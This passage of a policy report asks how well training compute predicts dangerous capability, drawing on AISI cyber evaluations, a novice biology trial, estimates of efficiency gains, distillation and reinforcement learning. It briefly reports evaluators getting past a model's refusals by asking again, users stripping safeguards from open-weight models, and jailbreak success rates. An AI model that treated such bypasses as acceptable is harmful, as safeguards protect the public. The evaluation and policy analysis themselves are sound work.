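Rough estimates are possible for some *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download. AISI published results for two Chinese ones in July 2026, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but it is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only some of them to process each token. According to the developer's report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it uses 49 billion at a time and trained on 33 trillion tokens. The usual approximation then gives

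6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

for the main run. Using the total number of parameters by mistake would give about 33 times as much.

Training compute is harder to estimate for the other model, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2. Its predecessor used 40 billion parameters for each token and trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, according to *GLM-5* (2026), which gives about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP. GLM-5.2 is the same size, according to a table in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), but may have trained on more data.

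GLM-5.2 did better than V4-Pro in AISI's tests. On the narrow tasks, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier, while V4-Pro matched the older Opus 4.5. AISI also uses *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model has to attack in many steps. On a range called The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, and V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5. If GLM-5.2 used about as much compute as GLM-5, it beat V4-Pro with about 30% less compute. GLM-5.2 also came out about two months after V4-Pro, so better methods may explain the difference.

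Overall, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the closed ones. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro is 3 to 6 months behind the leading models in general reasoning, which is similar to its lag of about five months on the narrow cyber tasks.

Another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, suggests that a model's cyber capability can lag behind its general capability. In a joint assessment, AISI and its American counterpart tested K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). K3 scored 32%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, although K3 does well on general benchmarks.

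The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 on answers from Anthropic's Claude models. Few of those answers would cover offensive hacking, because Anthropic blocks such requests. The suggestion is speculation based on a US official's accusation, and neither institute endorses it. If it is right, K3's weakness comes from its training data, and a compute figure would not reveal it. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* gives K3's total size as 2.8 trillion parameters, but that is not enough to estimate the training compute of a mixture-of-experts model.

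### What an attacker can use

Who can use a capability, and how easily, depends on how the developer releases the model. The two institutes tested the closed American models without the system-level safeguards that the public versions have. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. V4-Pro occasionally refused, but AISI got around this by asking again a few times. Once a developer releases a model's parameters, users can remove its safeguards and run it without monitoring.

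How dangerous a model is also depends on the price of running it. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, though that wouldn't help if the model got stuck at the same point every time. AISI found that models would probably still improve beyond 100 million tokens per attempt, and that recent models gained most from larger budgets. The same trained model can therefore be more dangerous when its user has more money.

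None of these tests measures harm. The Last Ones simulates a company network with about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. The model starts with access to the network, at least one route to the target is guaranteed, and nobody is defending it. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself. This result does not show that it could attack well-defended companies. Defenders can also use the same models to find and fix their own vulnerabilities.

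### A laboratory trial with novices

For biological weapons, the best evidence on how much models help people comes from a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They gave 153 people without laboratory experience a series of tasks resembling steps in producing a virus. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, while the others had only the internet. Of those with model access, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without.

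These percentages represent about four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, chance could easily hide a real effect. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points worse with a model to 7 points better. The trial is evidence against a very large benefit, such as a rise from 7% to 30%, but it does not rule out that the models doubled the success rate.

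The result shows that a model's knowledge does not necessarily lead to success in the lab. A novice may follow a correct explanation and still contaminate the sample, and a chatbot cannot do the physical work. A test of written answers would miss this gap between a model's dangerous capability and the help it gives in practice.

The trial is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, which may be better at spotting a novice's mistakes or planning around them. No comparable trial of 2026 models has come to light. The trial also doesn't show how much models help trained biologists, who already have the manual skills and may need help with different problems. And it didn't compare models trained with different amounts of compute. To measure how the help grows with compute, researchers would have to give different models to different groups, and with success rates this low they would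 need far more than 153 people.

### Two models on either side of 10^25

The EU's threshold sorts models into two classes, so one can check whether the more capable of two models falls in the higher class. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, was trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 came out five months later. Its developer's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 37 billion parameters used for each token and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold and less than a tenth of Llama's compute.

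The hardware figures support this estimate. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million hours of use on Nvidia H800 chips. For the estimate to be right, each chip would have averaged about 330 trillion operations per second. This is about a third of its rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, which is plausible for a large training run.

DeepSeek compared the two models on the same tests:

| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
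|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.6% | 88.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science) | 51.1% | 59.1% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 73.8% | 90.2% |
| Codeforces (percentile among human programmers) | 25.3 | 51.6 |

The models are equal on general knowledge, and DeepSeek-V3 is clearly ahead on science, mathematics and programming. The threshold therefore puts the two models in the wrong order. DeepSeek ran the tests itself and had an interest in the outcome, but the gaps in mathematics and programming are large.

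These are tests of general ability, so they don't prove that DeepSeek-V3 was more dangerous. Given the correlations that Ren and colleagues found, it probably had at least about as much hazardous knowledge as Llama. But DeepSeek-V3 is a false negative only if it was capable enough to need extra scrutiny. If neither model was, the threshold's error was including Llama. We also can't tell from a single pair how often the threshold fails. Most models far below 10^25 FLOP are small and weak, and the threshold correctly leaves them out.

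V4-Pro is a more worrying case because AISI has tested its cyber skills directly and found them close to those of a leading closed model on short tasks. Its main training run was only 3% below the threshold. DeepSeek then trained a separate specialist model for each of several subjects, partly by reinforcement learning, and trained a single model to combine their skills. If this extra training used more than 3% of the main run's compute, V4-Pro exceeds the threshold under the cumulative count suggested in the AI Act's recital, but not under the narrower count that Heim and Koessler prefer. GLM-5.2 would have needed about 42 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold in its main run.

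On these estimates, none of these models comes near the 10^26 operations in the Californian and New York laws.

### Gradual improvement and sudden success

A dangerous ability can appear suddenly even if the underlying skills improve gradually. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, as The Last Ones does, and a model completes each step with probability p. If the steps are independent and the model has to get every one right the first time, its chance of completing the attack is p^32.

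| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

A modest improvement in the success rate of each step, from 90% to 98%, turns an attack that almost always fails into one that works about half the time. Real models can retry a failed step, so actual figures will differ.

The ExploitBench results follow this pattern. The benchmark gives partial credit for each stage towards a working attack, and the last stage is running any code the attacker chooses on the target. GLM-5.2 scored 24% overall and K3 scored 32%, but neither reached the last stage on any of the 41 vulnerabilities. The leading American models scored 76% and reached the last stage on 20 of the 41, on average. A test that counted only the last stage would show no progress from GLM-5.2 to K3, then a large jump to the American models.

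It is less clear whether the jump in AISI's spring 2026 results was real. AISI's suite of narrow tasks has only six that take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks, so AISI could not tell how much longer the tasks could get before the models failed. AISI does not yet know whether the two models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

If dangerous capability rises gradually with compute, a model just below a fixed compute threshold is almost as dangerous as one just above it. The regulator has no natural place to set the threshold, but moving it somewhat higher or lower makes little difference. It can reasonably choose a threshold that covers as many models as its staff can examine.

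If dangerous capability jumps at some level of training compute, a threshold slightly above that level would miss models that can complete an attack, while one below it would also catch some that cannot. A regulator using the threshold to screen models should therefore set it well below where it expects the jump.

A regulator may not know how much compute it takes to produce a jump in capability, because the amount can differ between developers, and even between versions of one model. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview, and only the later one completed Cooling Tower, a cyber range that no model had solved before. A regulator that examined only the first version would have underestimated the model. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend that policymakers be able to replace a threshold's metric as well as update its value.

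Chemical regulators could use accident records to find a similar jump, the lower limit of about 5 tonnes for vapour cloud explosions. AI regulators have no comparable record, and the amount of compute needed to make a model useful for cyberattacks may be quite different from the amount needed to make it useful for building a biological weapon.

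## How fast does the compute needed for a given capability fall?

Even if a regulator knew how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model, the figure would soon be out of date, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and its much smaller gpt-oss-20b (2025) took about the same compute to train, yet gpt-oss-20b scores far higher on the MMLU benchmark. From comparisons like this, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed for a given score has fallen by a factor of 2 to 5 each year.

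*Algorithmic efficiency* is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. The name is slightly misleading, because better data counts as well as better algorithms. To compare models from different years, researchers use *effective compute*:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since a reference year

If methods are three times as efficient as they were in 2023, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023 terms, because matching it with 2023 methods would have taken that many operations. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) compares the effect to the developer owning a larger fleet of chips.

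### Where the savings come from

Some savings come from a model's architecture, the way its calculations are arranged. Before 2017, many language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time. The Transformer, which compares all the tokens in a passage with one another, then replaced them. Mixture-of-experts designs later reduced the compute needed by roughly another factor of two.

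Other savings come from changes to the training recipe, such as a new rule for adjusting the parameters at each step. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested a series of these changes one at a time on small models. Most cut the compute needed by less than half. All the changes together, including the switch from LSTMs, cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, which is too high because the improvements overlap.

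Developers also save compute by filtering out poor text and adding text written for training, some of it by other models. Epoch AI suspects that better data accounts for most of the recent gains. If efficiency had improved tenfold each year, it would have risen about a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Both models are Transformers, and the differences in their design look far too small to explain a gain that large.

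### How researchers estimate the rate

The simplest method is to choose a level of performance and measure how the compute needed to reach it falls over time. An early study of image recognition found a 44-fold fall between 2012 and 2019. But the result depends on the chosen level, as Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains. Older methods can reach an easy target with only a little more compute than newer ones, so the improvement looks small. The older methods might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard target, which makes the improvement look enormous.

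Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, avoided choosing a level by adapting the scaling law for loss. They assumed that each parameter and each token becomes more valuable every year:

N_eff = N × e^(a × years)

D_eff = D × e^(d × years)

Here a and d are the yearly rates of improvement for parameters (N) and tokens (D). Compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate a + d. The team fitted the equation to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months. It therefore fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, which people usually round to 3. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a yearly factor of 6.3 to 1.8.

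Developers improved their methods and increased their compute at the same time, so it is hard to separate the two effects statistically. The equation also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction. Anson Ho, the first author, accepts in Epoch AI's review that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

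In their 2025 work on combined benchmarks, Ho and colleagues found that b, the quality of the training method, rose by 0.297 units a year among leading models. Since k, the slope of capability against ln(C), averaged 0.168, the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The result is very sensitive to k. If k is small, extra compute adds little capability, so better methods must explain more of the progress. Taking k from the Llama 2 models alone gives a factor of 4, and taking it from Llama 3.1 gives 20. With statistical uncertainty included, the range is 1 (no improvement) to 50.

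The highest widely discussed estimate comes from Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers have proposed an international ban on training above a compute limit. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), he used an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores, he fitted a line to the compute and release dates of the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. Across 12 scores, the factor by which the compute needed fell each year ranged from 2 to almost 30,000. The median was 16, and an average that gave more weight to the scores he trusted was 57.

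One of the 12 scores, 45 points, accounts for much of the difference between Scher's median of 16 and his weighted average of 57. Without it, the weighted average would be about 25. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in his data to reach 45 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached that score about a week later with far less compute, and Scher acknowledges that methods did not improve tenfold in that week. In reply to a critic, he reran the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B and got an average of 44 and the same median.

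A comparison between two models from Alibaba gives his figures some support, because it holds the developer constant. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and used roughly a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a 40-fold fall per year. It did better than the older model on most tests when it reasoned before answering, and even the two base models performed similarly. However, the newer model writes such long answers that it costs more to run.

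| Estimate | What it is based on | Yearly factor | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments on small models, extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1 | Depends on the extrapolation |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.8 to 6.3, or 1.5 to 64 with updated data |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 38 benchmarks combined | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Anson Ho's judgement of all the evidence | 10 | 2 to 50 |
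| Scher | Least compute for a given index score, 2023–2025 | 16 or 57 | 2 to 200 around his own best guess of 20 |

The estimates disagree partly because they count different things. The 2024 estimate counts only the compute used in the main training run and measures only how well a model predicts text. Scher's benchmark scores include the benefits of post-training, but his compute figures mostly leave out the compute it used, so those benefits look like pure gains in efficiency. He thinks post-training used less than 10% as much compute as the main run for most of his models. He also included models that had learned from the outputs of stronger ones (distillation), while the 2025 study tried to exclude them. Developers may also have tuned recent models to do well on popular benchmarks, which would inflate any estimate based on test scores.

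Many researchers still use the lower figures. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes the 8.4-month halving time in its baseline, along with a 9-month halving time for image recognition. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that the factor was about 4 a year.

### Savings that grow with scale

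Both of Ho and colleagues' main estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training LSTMs and Transformers at a range of small sizes. The Transformer was 6 times as efficient as the LSTM with about 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

They then extended the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching to Transformers would reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 352. The better balance between model size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended would reduce it by a further factor of 3.7, and all the other changes combined by a factor of 2.6. Together, these would reduce it by a factor of roughly 3,400. In small training runs, the same improvements reduce it by a factor of less than 100.

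The largest LSTM runs in the experiment used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 depends on the trend continuing for another five orders of magnitude of compute. Ho suggests repeating the experiment at larger scales. Still, other researchers have also found that Transformers benefit more than LSTMs from extra compute.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, past rates of efficiency improvement are a poor guide to how quickly the compute needed for today's capabilities will fall. If nobody had improved on the Transformer since it appeared, developers would still have trained larger Transformers each year, and each would have beaten an LSTM of equal compute by a wider margin. Efficiency measured against LSTMs would therefore seem to keep rising, even though a capability that took 10^25 FLOP one year would still take 10^25 FLOP the next.

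Developers have kept reducing the compute needed for a given capability. The Qwen models are both Transformers, so the switch from LSTMs cannot explain the tenfold difference between them. Epoch AI notes that capabilities rose over the past year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than savings that depend on scale do.

### Catching up and moving ahead

Scher distinguishes between catch-up progress and frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed for a capability some model already has. Frontier progress is the rise, due to better methods, in the best capability anyone can reach with a given amount of compute. Catch-up may well be faster, because later developers know the capability is possible, may have read how the first developer achieved it, and can train on the outputs of that developer's model.

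Frontier progress is harder to measure than catch-up, because it requires knowing how well an old method would have worked with far more compute, and usually nobody has tried. A regulator can observe catch-up directly if developers publish their compute. Catch-up is also the more relevant rate for a fixed threshold, because it determines how soon a model below the threshold can do what once required a model above it.

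In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue that greater efficiency has two effects at once. The *access effect* makes a given capability cheaper, so more developers can reach it. The *performance effect* lets developers get more capability from the same budget, so those with the largest budgets can reach new capabilities first.

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^25 FLOP today, and a large developer can use 10^26 FLOP but a small one only 10^24. If the requirement falls by a factor of 3 a year, the small developer can reach the capability in about two years. If it falls by a factor of 6 a year, the small developer can reach it in about 15 months. In either case, the large developer can by then do with the same budget what would take 10^27 FLOP today. It still has 100 times as much effective compute as the small one and may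 have developed a more dangerous capability.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the training compute of the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. If efficiency also improves threefold a year, their effective compute would grow about fifteenfold. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that large developers gain more from each new method, which would widen their lead further.

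Pilz and colleagues include the price of chips in their model because it helps determine who can afford to train. Computation per dollar has doubled about every two years. If efficiency also triples every year, the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of about 4.2 a year. Cheaper chips do not change a threshold set in FLOP, but they increase the number of developers who can afford to train just below it.

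The leaders' advantage shrinks when a task has a natural ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so extra compute now improves them very little. A leader can also lose its advantage by releasing a model's parameters, because others can then use the model without training their own.

A fixed threshold should therefore still catch the first model with each new dangerous capability, as long as the largest developers are the first to reach it. But it will miss more and more of the later models with the same capability. Pilz and colleagues recommend using the time before those models arrive to prepare. For example, a leading developer could use its model to find software vulnerabilities so that companies can fix them before weaker models can exploit them. They doubt that this would work as well for biological weapons, where attackers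 may have a large natural advantage.

### Three years of drift

If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor g each year, then after t years it is

C(t) = C(0) / g^t

The table applies this to a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today.

| Yearly factor | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |
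| 16 | 6.3 × 10^23 | 3.9 × 10^22 | 2.4 × 10^21 |

A training run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy 53,000 A100 chips for a week. Three years later, reaching the same capability in a week would take about 2,000 chips at the lowest rate in the table, about 245 at the middle rate, and 13 at the highest. Even at the lowest rate, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would be 27 times too high for this capability within three years, unless the regulator lowered it.

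In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. He warns that this progress could eventually make compute-based controls unworkable, for instance if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. At a constant factor of 60, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would need only 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP in three years, which one A100 could perform in less than two days.

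The highest rates are unlikely to continue for that long. Several of Scher's lines cover only seven to nine months, during which many developers began training models to reason, a change each developer can make only once. If that change cut the compute needed by a factor of 10, as Epoch AI estimates, then over nine months it would look like a fall of more than 20-fold a year.

Differences between developers can also look like progress over time. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the compute needed for a given capability can differ between developers by a factor of up to 61, while improvements shared by the whole industry reduced it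 by a factor of only 7.5 over the entire period studied. The compute needed can drop suddenly when an efficient developer matches an inefficient one, but it will not keep dropping at that speed.

Small models may also be unable to hold enough knowledge. At 20 training tokens per parameter, 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP can train a model with about 4.5 billion parameters. That model would have to match one that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today and could have about 300 billion parameters. Ho and colleagues extended their trend over 2014 to 2023 and got a total reduction in compute of about 22,000-fold, but they never observed even a 10,000-fold reduction in their data. They warn that they have no compelling evidence that modern methods let extremely small models match much larger ones.

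A rapid fall over a single year is more plausible. In September 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on Scher's index after training with about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher predicted that within a year some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP (a twentieth as much). A commenter who had criticised Scher's method predicted 3 × 10^23 FLOP (about a thirteenth), though he expected this measure to overstate true catch-up progress. The deadline passed on 29 September 2026, and no published check of either forecast has been found.

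## What do distillation, post-training and inference compute do to the link?

Better methods gradually lower the compute needed for a capability across the industry. Three common practices can also make a single model much more capable than you would expect from its own training compute. A developer can train the model on a stronger model's answers (distillation), train it further after the main run (post-training), or let it compute for longer when someone uses it (inference compute).

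### Learning from a stronger model

In ordinary training, a language model learns only from the token that came next in the text. In classic *distillation*, a "student" model instead tries to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to every possible next token. The student's loss is

loss = −Σ p_teacher(v) × ln p_student(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Suppose a sentence begins "The patient had a". The original text may show only that "fever" came next. The teacher might give "fever" 50%, "cough" 20% and "bicycle" almost nothing, so the student learns about all three from one example.

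A simpler version needs only the teacher's written answers. The teacher solves many problems, and the developer fine-tunes the student on the solutions with the ordinary loss. This takes little compute because the student is usually small, has already had its main training run, and doesn't have to discover the solutions by trial and error.

DeepSeek used the simpler version in January 2025. It had built R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, from DeepSeek-V3. The company then used R1 to generate 800,000 examples and fine-tuned six smaller models on them (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved on the first attempt.

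| Model | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (difficult science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student, Llama 70B | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Student, Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student, Llama 8B | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Student, Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
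| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.2 | 59.1 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The fine-tuning itself took little compute. Each example had at most 32,768 tokens, and DeepSeek went through the set two or three times. For the 32-billion-parameter student, this comes to at most 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 0.5% of the compute in DeepSeek-V3's main training run.

The students' main training runs took far more compute. Alibaba says it trained its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. The 32-billion-parameter model therefore took up to 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual approximation, about as much as DeepSeek-V3. The 7-billion-parameter student is a better example of a small model doing well. Its main run took up to about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, a quarter of V3's total, yet the student clearly beat V3 in competition mathematics and narrowly beat it in programming.

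However, that student scored 10 points below V3 on science questions, and the smallest student scored only 9 points above the 25% expected from guessing. Small students seem to learn methods of reasoning more easily than facts. If the same is true of dangerous subjects, a small student would learn less of its teacher's knowledge of virology than of its skill at working through a problem.

To test whether a small model could do as well without a teacher, DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. The result scored 47.0% on AIME, 55.0% on GPQA Diamond and 40.2% on LiveCodeBench. The distilled version scored 26, 7 and 17 points higher. A regulator who counted only the main run's compute would give both versions the same figure.

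Distillation can also happen by accident. DeepSeek found that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it says it did not add them intentionally. Some of V3's ability may therefore come from computation that OpenAI paid for, and V3's own training compute would not include it.

### What students fail to inherit

In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) trained student models with between 0.5 billion and 14 billion parameters on answers from a 235-billion-parameter teacher. After training on general material that included the teacher's reasoning, the largest student scored 90.4% on general multiple-choice tests, compared with the teacher's 95.4%. On open-ended mathematics, the largest student scored 74.7%, the smallest 22.4% and the teacher 92.1%.

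Narrow training made small students worse at other tasks. When the team used only mathematical examples, the smallest student scored 8.2% on general open-ended tasks after learning from full reasoning, but 31.8% after learning from short answers to the same problems. For the largest student, the difference was less than 2 points.

A better teacher does not reliably produce a better student. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compared two teachers of equal size and nearly equal average accuracy (58.98% and 58.92%). One had learned to reason more concisely, and its student scored 56.9%, about 2 points less than the other teacher's student, perhaps because a small model cannot follow such compressed reasoning. Earlier work cited in *Beyond Imitation* (2026) also found that small models can struggle with reasoning written by much stronger ones. A regulator therefore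 could not infer a student's ability from its teacher's training compute alone.

Students may also learn answers without the understanding behind them. *Probing to Refine* (2026) reports that distillation makes existing weaknesses in generalisation worse. A distilled model may solve 5 − 2 = 3 but fail on 3 + 2 = 5. A student can match its teacher's accuracy and still lose some of the structure of its reasoning, according to research reviewed in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026). It is also unclear whether a student inherits its teacher's ability to estimate when it is likely to be wrong, which *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) calls largely untested for agents.

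Distillation can also change how safely a model behaves. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared models distilled from a reasoning teacher with ordinary models tuned to follow instructions. On harmless prompts, the distilled models produced stereotypes more often (10.5% against 4.9%) and toxic output only slightly more often (20.3% against 17.7%), but they protected private information better. A student may therefore be less dangerous than its teacher because it knows less, or more dangerous because it is less careful, and its training compute does not indicate which.

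### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

*Reinforcement learning* rewards a model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones. It works especially well when a computer can check the result, as with a mathematical answer or a program that must pass tests.

DeepSeek first used it on V3's base model to produce R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1. At each step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. A program marked every attempt, mainly for whether the final answer was right. The training algorithm then gave each attempt a value called its *advantage*:

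advantage = (reward − average reward for the question) / standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and get a reward of 1, while the other 12 are wrong and get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right answers get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. The algorithm then makes the reasoning in the right answers more probable and the reasoning in the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 attempts are right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

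The model's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% after 10,400 steps and about 5.3 million attempts. The training took about 101,000 hours of chip time, which was 3.75% as much as the main run, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025).

The finished R1 needed further training, which brought the total for both models to 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of what DeepSeek had used for V3. R1 scored 12 points higher than V3 on GPQA Diamond, a gain that Denain's data suggest would normally take about ten times the training compute. Including the extra 5% in R1's total would therefore hardly make compute a better guide to its capability.

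The extra training also made the model more vulnerable to jailbreaks. When DeepSeek tested both models with a large set of them, it got unsafe answers 36.4% of the time from V3 and 85.9% of the time from R1. Adding an external filter reduced R1's rate to 4.3%, but people who download the model can run it without one.

### Gains measured in training compute

To compare such improvements, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced the *compute-equivalent gain*. They asked how much training compute a model would need to match the improved model's score without the improvement. If C is the compute actually used and C′ is the compute needed to match the score,

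compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

A gain of 5 means the improvement raises performance as much as using five times the training compute would, at least on that test. The table shows some of the estimates.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 | 2.5% | Unchanged |
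| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 on some tests | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | More than 9 | None | 10 times |
| An agent program that organises the model's work | More than 10 in programming | None | About 80 times |
| A trained checker that picks the best of 100 solutions | More than 26 in mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |

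Davidson and colleagues took scores from other papers instead of running their own experiments, so they could often calculate only a lower limit. They found that a tool-using model with 6.7 billion parameters had beaten GPT-3, which they estimated had used 20 times as much training compute.

A gain on one test can also exaggerate the overall improvement. Giving a model a calculator helps with arithmetic but not much else, while more training compute usually helps with many tasks. Davidson and colleagues did not know how much several methods would add in combination, so the separate gains can't simply be multiplied.

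### How far reinforcement learning scales

Khatri and colleagues studied what happens as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. In experiments totalling more than 400,000 hours of chip time, they found that the share of problems solved, R, followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For the paper's best training method, B was about 2. With B at 2, a tenfold increase in compute can take a model from 9% to 91% of its possible gain, and the next tenfold increase adds only 9 percentage points.

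The ceiling depends on the method as well as on compute. In one test, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. The starting model matters too. A larger mixture-of-experts model beat an 8-billion-parameter model's result with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

The curve predicted results well over a short range. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first half of a run of 100,000 hours and correctly forecast the second half. But they measured performance mainly on mathematics problems similar to those used in training. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested this curve and a simpler one in which the score rises steadily with the logarithm of compute. Both gave reliable forecasts in mathematics up to twice the compute, but results in programming and planning varied more. A regulator could not confidently use either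 curve to predict the effect of a tenfold increase in compute.

Reinforcement learning now takes a larger share of training than it did for R1-Zero. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI increased reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar jump between Grok 3 and Grok 4. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share of total compute to use for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for models with 50 million parameters to 28% for models with 680 million. Leading models are hundreds of times larger, so the best share for them could be quite different. No developer of a leading closed model is known to have published the share it used in 2026.

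Even a published total would not show how the compute was used. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) points out that it is split between generating attempts, marking them and updating the model. Two developers with equal totals could split them quite differently and get different results.

### More compute for each answer

A model can use extra compute after training by reasoning for longer. On mathematics competition problems from 2024, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem and solved 61.8% of them. It used fewer than 7,000 tokens on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o wrote an average of 711 tokens and solved 24.7%, though the two models also differ in other ways.

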